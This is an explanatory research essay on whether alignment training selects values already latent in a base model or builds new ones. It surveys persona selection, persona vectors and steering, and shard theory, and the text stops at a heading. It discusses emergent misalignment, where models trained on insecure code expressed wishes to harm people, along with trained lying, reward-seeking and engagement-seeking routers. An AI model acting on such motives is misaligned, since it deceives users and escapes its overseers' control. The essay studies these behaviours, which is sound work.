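# Experiments that could tell whether alignment training selects a model's values or builds them

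## What pretraining and post-training do, and what counts as a value

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn one into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and judgements of which answers are good. Part of this later training, called alignment training, aims to shape the model's conduct, for example so that it tells the truth or refuses to help with a poisoning. Researchers disagree about what alignment training does. On one view, the model has already learned from a huge body of text how to act like many kinds of people, including honest people and liars, and alignment training selects one of these ways of acting. On the other view, alignment training builds motives the model did not have. If the first view is right, the content of the early text matters a good deal, while if the second is right, more depends on the later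 examples and how well they cover the important cases.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The developer starts with a network whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are random, and trains it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web pages, code and scientific papers. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a current open recipe, reports that the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens.

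Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large base model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. A post-trained model names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

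A base model learns more than facts, because continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires tracking each one's goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite cases like this to support the view that post-training elicits and refines one of the many characters, or personas, that a base model can simulate. They also point out that a base model works as a crude assistant, with no change to its weights, if the prompt opens with sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well.

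Midtraining comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the developer chooses the text more carefully and includes more of what the finished model will need. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes specialised material into general text. Some researchers use midtraining to influence a model's values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) train base models at this stage on documents about a rule or a motive, written as ordinary prose with no user or assistant.

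Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mostly by three methods.

- In supervised finetuning the model trains on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, so the model learns to produce answers like the ones in the examples.
- Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers is better, a second model learns to predict their verdicts as a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal from the pairs themselves, without the second model.
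- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics or code. Attempts that pass become more likely, and nobody has to write out a model answer.

Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the totals for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI: 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining (including the stage that teaches the model to handle long documents) and 45 billion of post-training, which is under one per cent of the total. Post-training takes up a larger share of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for all the base-model stages of the 32-billion-parameter model and about nine for post-training. Lambert adds that reinforcement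 learning takes a growing share of the computation in the strongest models, so the argument that post-training is too slight to create anything new is weaker than it was a few years ago.

The stages have also become harder to separate. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, and the K2 Team put transcripts of AI agents into theirs, already in the model's chat format. The K2 Team's pretraining corpus contains instruction-following data too, and about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Such a base model has been trained on many examples of assistant behaviour before post-training begins, so an experimenter who finds a value in it cannot assume that the value came from human writing.

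### Two technical choices: how many weights move, and what the model rereads

Any kind of finetuning can either adjust every weight, which is called full-weight finetuning, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. For an *m* × *n* weight matrix, the correction is, up to a scaling factor, a product ABᵀ, where A is *m* × *r*, B is *n* × *r*, and the rank *r* is far smaller than *m* or *n*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

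Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained models on programming and mathematics with both LoRA and full finetuning. At the usual ranks, LoRA learned substantially less of the new subject but kept more of the base model's other abilities. The weight changes from full finetuning had a rank 10 to 100 times greater than typical LoRA settings allow. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA also introduces strong new directions into the weight matrices that full finetuning does not, and they traced much of LoRA's forgetting to these directions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites further work in which instruction-tuned LoRA models stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge. So if a low-rank finetune fails to install an unfamiliar motive, the method may be the cause, and full finetuning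 on the same examples might have succeeded.

Replay data is ordinary pretraining text mixed into later training so that the model does not forget what it learned. With a replay share *p*, each training example comes from the old text with probability *p* and otherwise from the new. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that a share of one per cent was enough to prevent forgetting in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues used equal parts of old and new text when midtraining much larger models.

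Replay, which mixes general pretraining text into the target data, can improve learning of the target as well as protect old knowledge. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), it improved instruction following as much as training on 1.87 times as much data would have. Two studies may therefore differ on how readily a model takes up a new value only because they used replay differently.

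### A value as a pattern of choice

Experiments on values need a definition of "value" that they can test. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that values are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. The paper uses scenarios that each describe a situation and offer exactly two actions. It defines a value as a rule that picks one action in every scenario, and it counts a scenario as a conflict between two values only if they pick different actions.

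Suppose a friend who did a job badly asks for a reference. Honesty favors a candid letter and loyalty favors a warm one, so the letter the model writes is evidence about which value it prioritizes. If the friend had done the job well, both values would favor the same letter, and the model's choice wouldn't show which one it prioritizes. A single scenario is still weak evidence that a model holds a value, because on this definition holding a value means choosing in line with it across many situations and over various competing values.

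A belief differs from a value because it concerns how the world is. A navigation assistant that falsely believes a bridge is closed will send drivers the long way round, even though it still judges routes by how quick they are. Correcting the belief changes the advice back. Style also differs from value. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. One is brusque and the other sympathetic, but both recommend a little practice and some rest. Preference training that moved a model from the first reply to the second would change its manner and leave its advice roughly the same.

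The easiest mistake is to confuse holding a value with being able to describe it. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire about values and then 3,000 everyday dilemmas drawn from Reddit. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the human participants. Ignorance of the values can hardly explain the gap, because the four models tested on which action best fitted a named value were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average.

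Newer models show something similar. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with responses to concrete conflicts in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the conflicts than on the questionnaire in all ten models, and conformity ranked lower in nine.

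The figure of 0.32 is uncertain because the size of the gap depends on how the experimenter asks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that agreement between stated and acted preferences rises substantially if models may stay neutral on the abstract questions, and falls to about zero or below if they may stay neutral in the concrete cases. Training experiments give firmer support for the distinction between stated and acted preferences. Baines and colleagues taught a model a charter of rules, then trained it on a small number of conflicting examples. Afterward the model chose profit over the charter in most test cases, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

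Choices are also imperfect evidence of a model's values because they change with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues told models to argue for one side of a conflict, the priority of the relevant value shifted as expected in 93 of 100 model-value combinations. A model that acts honestly only when told to play an honest adviser has only shown that it can follow the instruction. Tests of a trained value therefore need prompts that don't tell the model which side to favor.

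### Five thousand honest answers

Suppose a developer finetunes a base model on 5,000 prompts in which a lie would be convenient, each paired with an honest answer. In one prompt, someone asks whether a dull manuscript is ready for a publisher. In another, someone wants help explaining away a missed payment. After finetuning, the model is also honest in situations the examples did not cover. For instance, when working as a programming agent, it reports a mistake of its own that no one else had noticed.

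Liu and colleagues ran something close to this for 66 different values. They generated 5,000 prompts for each value, kept only the answers that fitted it, finetuned four base models, and scored the results on conflict scenarios. If a model chose in line with honesty at a rate *a* before training and a higher rate *a′* after, its score is (*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), the share of the possible increase that training achieved. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.5. Training consistently moved the models towards the intended value. But the score measures only how far a model moved, so it can't distinguish between different changes inside the network that produce the same shift.

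Saying that the model already had honesty means that pretraining had given it a usable standard of honest conduct, which it could apply to manuscripts, missed payments and programming mistakes. But it had no settled tendency to answer by that standard, and could just as easily continue the text as a flatterer would. Training on the 5,000 examples gave it the tendency to answer honestly. Its honesty about the programming mistake came from pretraining, which had already connected that case with the others.

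If the model acquired honesty, the base model had no standard of honesty for training to bring forward. The base model may well have been able to define the word and tell a true statement from a false one, but it did not combine these abilities into a way of choosing what to say. On this view, training on the 5,000 examples combined them, and the model is honest about its programming mistake because what it learned was general enough to apply to a new case.

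Under both accounts, the trained model tells the truth in new situations, so observing this cannot favour either. Examining the base model first also settles little. If the base model often lies, someone who thinks training selects values can reply that it was continuing the text as a liar would and could equally have continued it as an honest person. If a careful prompt brings out honest answers before any finetuning, someone who thinks training builds values can reply that playing an honest character on request falls short of being honest without being asked.

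Researchers can learn more from experiments that change where a value could have come from or what happens to it afterwards. There are three main approaches. One is to teach a model beliefs and motives that its pretraining text did not contain, often through synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on machine-written documents that treat an invented claim or motive as real. Another is to alter the pretraining, keep all later training the same, and compare the resulting values. The third is to train in one disposition that the base model already supported and another it had no example of, then measure how long each lasts during further training on something else.

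## The view that post-training selects values the model already has

The selection view grew out of a claim about knowledge and style. In *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a developer should need only a fairly small set of examples to turn a base model into a good assistant.

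Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay written when Claude 3.7 was new, defends the intuition but calls the hypothesis wrong as stated. A few thousand examples do change a model a great deal, but the improvement shows up on a narrow set of chat evaluations and often doesn't carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also gets base models to write out long chains of reasoning and raises their scores on other reasoning tests, which is hard to call superficial. The essay still describes all this as elicitation, meaning that post-training draws out and amplifies behaviour that pretraining left latent. Its main evidence is that supervised training on as many as 14.3 million instructions improved models at mathematics, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems then improved them much more. This would be surprising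 if the training had to supply the mathematics itself. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model can attempt each problem many times during reinforcement learning and so may train on far more text than the number of problems suggests.

Neither version of the claim is about values. A base model that can do algebra may need only a little more training to do it reliably. The same may be true of honesty, but that needs an argument, because we can test whether a model can do algebra by checking its answers, and no test that simple shows that a base model already values honesty.

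### The persona selection model

One argument for this view comes from the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who credit earlier writers with the basic idea. The characters that a base model can simulate have coherent goals and standards. Pretraining also leaves the network with many competing hypotheses about the character called the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then makes some of these hypotheses more probable and others less. On this account, values come as part of a character, so a developer who selects the right character also gets its values.

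A training example works as evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of person would give the answer the developer wants to a given prompt, and they predict that training on that answer will make the Assistant more like that person. Formally, the process resembles Bayesian updating over characters. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt, the standing instructions it works under, confidential. The assistant could claim to have no system prompt, or it could say that it can't disclose the contents. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so training on it should favour characters who are willing to lie, and the assistant may then lie in unrelated conversations.

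Preference training fits this scheme less neatly. *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* points out that raters usually judge one response at a time for qualities like helpfulness and accuracy, not which character they would like to deal with over the long run. If they tend to choose the more agreeable answer, the character who best fits all their choices may be a flatterer. The essay reports no experiments, but its example shows how selection could go wrong without creating a new motive.

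Marks and colleagues limit their claim in ways that matter for testing it. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so they say the network learns during post-training that the Assistant knows it. They think training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than one consistent person, and that the conversation narrows the range further. They use this to explain why many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can lead a model to comply with the next one. They also allow that a model may drop out of character or play the character badly. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, replied that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. They leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains.

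Each of these concessions is reasonable, but together they make the persona selection model hard to refute from behaviour alone, because a strange answer can always be explained as the model simulating its persona poorly.

Training could in principle build a motive from nothing instead of reusing a character the model already has. Networks that began with random weights have reached superhuman play at Go through reinforcement learning, without any human games to learn from. Marks and colleagues argue that a pretrained network is more likely to reuse a character because it already has flexible machinery for simulating people who pursue goals. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful and knowledgeable person could, which this machinery can produce with little change. Deep learning also probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for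 different uses in different vertebrates.

That last step is a conjecture, and the studies Marks and colleagues cite give conflicting evidence. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, whereas Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models finetuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Marks and colleagues accept that the growth of post-training may weaken the case that it only elicits what the model already has, but their impression is that the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse at the end of 2025 than at the start.

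### Insecure code and other narrow lessons

The best-known evidence comes from models that generalized far beyond their training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards the models expressed desires to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain it by the kind of person who would write such code. A competent and decent programmer would not slip a vulnerability into a program that someone else had asked for, but a malicious or subversive one might, and so might someone who treats every request as a joke. On this account, training on the code makes these characters more probable, so the model also expresses their other attitudes.

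Two later experiments from Betley's group make the role of pretraining clearer. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The bird names don't contain that number, so the model must have learned it in earlier training. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, from finetuning examples that showed only that version of the character. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the original film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator.

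Emergent misalignment largely depends on what the prompt implies about the speaker. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. (both 2025) studied a remedy called inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt so that the bad behaviour is acceptable in context. For example, if the training answers contain insecure code, the prompt is changed to ask for insecure code. The model trains on essentially the same answers but doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks et al. compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

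This result is evidence against any account on which harmful answers corrupt a model simply by being harmful. It is weaker evidence that the model is selecting a character, because another explanation doesn't involve characters. A model that follows instructions will often write insecure code when someone asks for it, so it has little to learn from examples in which the user asks, and a small change to the weights is less likely to affect its other behavior. The original examples require a larger change because the model has to do something harmful that nobody requested. Both explanations predict less misalignment when the user asks for the insecure code. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how much the weights change in each case, or find prompts that leave the model just as much to learn but imply a better character.

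Another objection is that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result equally well in hindsight. A commenter raised this in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, which Marks and colleagues joined. Most people who write insecure code are untrained and mean no harm. So if the models had stayed friendly, a defender could have said that training had selected a well-meaning but sloppy programmer. A co-author of the essay replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary sloppiness. By the co-author's estimate, about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that opens a file's permissions to everyone. The commenter answered that lazy programmers do this to get rid of error messages, but admitted that the opposite result would have been harder to explain for the bird names.

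The author also said that a failure to find emergent misalignment would not have been strong evidence against the persona selection model. The finding can still support the model strongly, because a result that a theory makes fairly likely and its rivals make very unlikely is strong evidence for the theory, even if its absence would have counted only a little against it. The argument therefore depends on how unlikely the finding was under rival theories. Many researchers did find it surprising, and the author reports having moved towards the persona view because of it. The commenter's request for predictions made in advance is still fair, since people are poor judges of what they would have predicted.

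Some behaviour looks inherited because no developer would have trained it. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, and the paperclips probably did come from pretraining. But the researchers had already written that the model had a secret goal, so it only had to fill in a plausible one. Its answer is not evidence that Claude was already pursuing paperclips.

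An experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) is harder to classify. They trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of this. Marks and colleagues take this to show that a description can shape a character just as demonstrations can. That seems right, but the experimenters invented Pangolin, so the model had not learned the character in pretraining. It had learned about German and about AI assistants, and it combined the two afterwards. This is recombination, the middle position between selecting a disposition and building one. A new motive may be harder to assemble this way than a habit of speech such as answering in German.

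### Directions inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the characters in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each active on only a few kinds of text. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, used one on versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active after the harmful finetuning. Strengthening this feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The finetuning had apparently strengthened a feature that the network already used to represent bad people.

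A simpler tool is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced. The experimenter collects text in which a model displays a trait and text in which it displays the opposite, averages the activations for each, and subtracts:

*v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation with the opposite)

Steering, which means adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes, should then produce more of the trait. Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and making things up, and found that both training data and prompts could move a model along them. If such a vector exists before post-training and still works afterwards, post-training probably didn't create it.

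Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B. They looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints saved during the model's pretraining and released by its developers. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, they described a man called Alex as cruel in one version and kind in another, then had the model continue sentences such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only continuations scoring above 50 on both were used to compute the trait's vector. They then tested steering with the vectors on 20 new prompts that didn't describe Alex's character.

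By 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract vectors that steered the network. In an example from a slightly later checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, the network was asked to continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors. Without steering, it wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". Humour, however, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

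To check that the vectors carried information about the traits, the team compared them with random directions and with vectors built from shuffled labels. When steering the checkpoint they came from, the real vectors changed the trait scores 3 to 10 times as much as these controls did. The absolute effect can be modest. On the final base model, the standard evil vector raised the average evil score by about 13 points from below 2, with great variation between answers.

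Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished OLMo-3 assistant, and those from later checkpoints had a stronger effect. Post-training changed how readily steering brought out the traits. Supervised finetuning reduced the effect of steering towards impoliteness, and preference training reduced it for evil and sycophancy. The final reinforcement learning stage had little further effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume".

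Results for the second model, Apertus-8B, were more mixed. Vectors worked at its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining, and most kept working in the finished assistant. But vectors for evil from before about 13 trillion tokens, in a run of 15 trillion, had almost no effect on the assistant. The usable direction for evil still seems to have come from pretraining, since the later vectors worked better, but it settled only near the end. Even in OLMo-3, the earliest vectors pointed well away from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

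These experiments establish that the finished assistant reuses concepts from pretraining, but the method can't show that the motive was there too. A vector for evil captures the difference between writing about a cruel man and writing about a kind one. A model could represent that difference without any motive to be cruel, just as a crime writer can understand murder without wanting to commit it. At 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the network could only just produce coherent sentences, so it is hard to believe that it held anything that would count as a value.

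For three of the four traits in OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added a vector half as long as the network's typical activation. This shows that the network responds to the direction when pushed hard, but a much weaker internal signal, or a different one, might govern its ordinary behavior. There is also no single direction for evil. The team extracted vectors from dialogues and short stories as well, and any two of the three kinds had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet all of them made the network's continuations more evil. Finally, the study never set one trait against another, so it doesn't show which would prevail when they conflict.

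Lu and colleagues (2025) found an axis in the activations of finished models that tracks how much the model is behaving as an AI assistant, with helpful professionals near the Assistant's end. Pushing a model toward the other end made it seem to forget that it was an AI. Marks and colleagues stress that the same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. This suggests that the base models could already represent a character like the Assistant, but it doesn't show whether they had this particular Assistant, with its settled priorities among competing values.

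### Predicting which values travel together

If values come bundled in characters, training a model on one value should change others, and the model's state before training should help predict which ones. In one known case of such spillover, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and raised their error rates. Liu and colleagues examined spillover on a much larger scale in the October 2026 study discussed in the previous section.

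Besides the supervised finetuning, they ran preference training on 49 of their 66 values, with 4,000 pairs of answers for each. They did this on four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested every trained model on 11,188 scenarios covering all 66 values. This gives a table with 49 rows and 66 columns for each base model and training method. Each entry records how much training on the row's value moved the model towards or away from the column's value. As before, a gain is measured as a share of the possible increase. If the rate of choosing a value falls from *a* to *a′*, the entry is (*a′* − *a*)/*a*, so −1 means that the model has stopped choosing that value.

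Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the entries without using the results of the value training. They had the model write responses that supported each value and responses that opposed it, then used these to compute a persona vector for the value. They predicted that training on one value would increase another if the two had similar vectors. They also tried a related method based on the direction in which training would push the activations. The best of these activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual results. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the results, with a correlation of only 0.05.

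Even a perfect similarity measure could only have achieved a correlation of about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and spillover can differ. For instance, training on candour might make a model less tactful, while training on tact left its candour unchanged.

This is some of the better evidence for the selection view, partly because the predictions came from measurements that made no use of the training results, so the complaint about hindsight doesn't apply. The predictions also did far better than the obvious alternative. The arrangement of values was much the same from one model to another. When Liu and colleagues compared the similarities among all 66 values across models and training methods, the average rank correlation was 0.84, as one would expect if both families had picked up the arrangement from human writing.

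Still, 0.45 is well short of 0.89, and some of the predictive power may have little to do with the model's internals. Liu and colleagues also compared the sample responses using a small off-the-shelf model that represents the meaning of sentences. This predicted spillover less well than the activation-based methods but substantially better than comparing descriptions, even though the small model had no access to the network under study. So spillover is partly predictable because the behaviour belonging to one value resembles the behaviour belonging to another, and anything that learns from examples should pick up on that.

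The remaining results are also consistent with the view that post-training builds values. If it built honesty out of concepts like truth and harm, this would presumably affect other values that draw on the same concepts, and researchers could predict which ones from the model's activations. All 66 values also came from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, and all of them can be found in ordinary human writing. An experiment on familiar values can show that pretraining shapes how they generalise, but it can't show what would happen with a value that had no example in the pretraining data.

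Liu and colleagues added a test that bears more directly on characters. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values and measured how similar the persona vectors within each set were. After training, they planted a response in the conversation that violated the intended values, added a neutral user message, and checked whether the model returned to its values or followed the bad example. Models trained on more similar values tended to return to them more, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured from written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

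A proponent of the selection view can say that similar values suggest a single recognisable character, which is harder to dislodge. But similar values may last simply because they effectively get more training, since the examples for each of six similar values also reinforce the other five. Researchers could find out whether coherence itself adds anything by giving the mixed sets extra examples until every value has received equal reinforcement.

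### What the tools may be missing

The internal evidence comes from methods that are better suited to finding old features than new ones, as Marks and colleagues concede. Features that a network reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns during post-training, in which case the ones researchers understand will mostly be reused ones. Marks and colleagues call this a streetlight effect and say it would make the evidence look too favourable to their own theory.

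The bias also comes from the design of the experiments. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model learns to describe that model's activations. If it works well on the finished assistant, then most of the old description still fits, but anything new will tend to end up in the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct. Tracing persona vectors forward from pretraining has a similar problem, because the search would never include a motive with no counterpart in the base model. Researchers could make the test fairer by working backwards, starting with whatever best predicts the finished assistant's choices in value conflicts and then checking whether earlier checkpoints contain it and use it in the same way.

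Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for new features directly and found that those specific to the post-trained model made up less than one per cent of the total in their setting. This figure, which Marks and colleagues cite, suggests that most of a network's features survive post-training. But the number of new features is a poor guide to how much they influence the model's choices. The new features that researchers have found often concern refusals, responses to false information and questions about the model's own emotions, and refusing a harmful request is an obvious sign of an assistant's values. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to tell whether such features extend the Assistant character or are learned from scratch.

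They also report their own experiment, which rules out the strictest form of selection, in which the finished model still only predicts text, with different odds on who is speaking. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. One is a simple probability problem about dice, which Claude likes, and the other is to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stops just before the user reports how the coin landed, and the model has to continue it. A plain text predictor should treat heads and tails about equally. Claude continued with "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88 per cent of the time and with "tails" 1 per cent of the time. The preference held across 50 variants with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped. The base model typically gave each result a probability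 of about one half.

The preference here appears in the user's words, where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, in which case the character would still explain the preference. They also allow that the network itself may have taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's. The base model could no doubt have written a character who dislikes poisoning people, but its own predictions showed no such preference before post-training.

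It is unclear, even to people sympathetic to the idea, how far a character can change and still count as selected. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter drew on the *AI 2027* scenario to suggest that heavy reinforcement learning would gradually distort the Assistant without replacing it. Marks and colleagues asked in reply whether this meant that the result would be descended from the Assistant but resemble no character in the pretraining data. If so, post-training would have started by selecting a character and ended with a motive that was not in the pretraining data.

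Selection could also produce a new disposition without changing any of the characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and Alice never gets the question, so neither deceives anyone, although the system as a whole does. In that case, post-training creates the rule for switching between two characters the model learned in pretraining.

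## The view that post-training builds new values

People who think post-training builds values usually start from reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward is only a signal that shapes how a system makes decisions, and that researchers often wrongly assume reward will be the trained system's goal.

### How reward could create a motive

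One of the simplest algorithms Turner has in mind, called REINFORCE, changes the weights θ after each attempt by

Δθ = α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward, and α sets the step size. Moving the weights along the gradient, ∇ log π(*a* | *s*), makes that action more probable. The reward only multiplies the step, so the network never has to observe or represent it.

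Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so training strengthens rules such as grabbing any rubbish in the middle of its view. Even if the robot later learns that the button changes its weights, Turner thinks it would have no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened decisions to press it. The robot might even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could change the robot's aim and so leave less rubbish in the bin.

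On this account, motives form during training, depend on what the network was doing when it was rewarded, and may not match what the developer wanted. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The agent had not learned from any human text, so training can't have selected this aim from a set of characters learned from such text.

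Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before the rewarded action. Because this isn't true in general, he revised the essay in November 2022, replacing it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The original claim fails because the gradient in the formula favours any change to the weights that makes the action more probable, even if the change doesn't strengthen the reasoning that led to the action. The correction arguably helps the construction view, since training could give the network a new way to produce the same action.

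Later in 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is a set of computations that past rewards have built up and that influences decisions in situations similar to those that led to the rewards. An agent can have many shards, which together make up its values. If the theory applies to language models, training could build one tendency in conversations and a conflicting one in programming tasks, without either belonging to a character.

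Unlike the robot, a language model has already read about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek reward by the time reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this difference. His essay also describes a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. The reward strengthens thoughts about reward, and the person comes to care about reward more. A language model that is already reasoning about its grader when it earns a high score is in a similar position. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought. The same algorithm could therefore build a new motive in the robot but strengthen one that the language model already had from pretraining.

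### What might change as reinforcement learning grows

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for what the persona selection model might leave out. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, with alien goals that it plays the Assistant only to serve.

They also describe an intermediate case, a router that switches between characters, as in the example of Alice and Bob. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to change character when a user seems bored and to stay with whichever character holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be crude and to work poorly in situations unlike those in training.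 But they agreed with a reader of the essay that there could be many degrees between a crude router and a shoggoth. The reader suggested that more post-training might produce a more sophisticated router.

Another reader suggested that GPT-4o may have learned during post-training to seek engagement, because some of its relationships with users seemed unlike anything in the pretraining text. This guess is not very strong, since human writing describes plenty of flatterers and cult leaders.

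The argument from scale is stronger when it is about what the training rewards. Marks and colleagues suggest that networks might rely less on characters if developers train them on tasks far from human experience, such as interpreting genomic data or directly running hundreds of factories. Characters from human writing would be less useful for such tasks, so the training itself might have to build more of the behaviour.

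Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this will happen, partly because each new model is also trained on text about earlier AI systems. If one generation learns to run factories, the next generation's pretraining text may include a factory-running AI as a character. This would complicate any test of the two views, because a motive that reinforcement learning built in one model could look like something its successor inherited from pretraining.

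Current models give little support to the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook's metadata. If the network had settled goals of its own, they would probably show up in such cases, but its output mostly resembles a base model's. One exception is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when they gave it the beginning of a numbered recipe for anthrax, even though the text had no user or assistant. As with the coin flip, training had affected more than the Assistant's lines, but a refusal that spreads beyond those lines is very different from an alien goal.

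### Measuring what a model does for its grader

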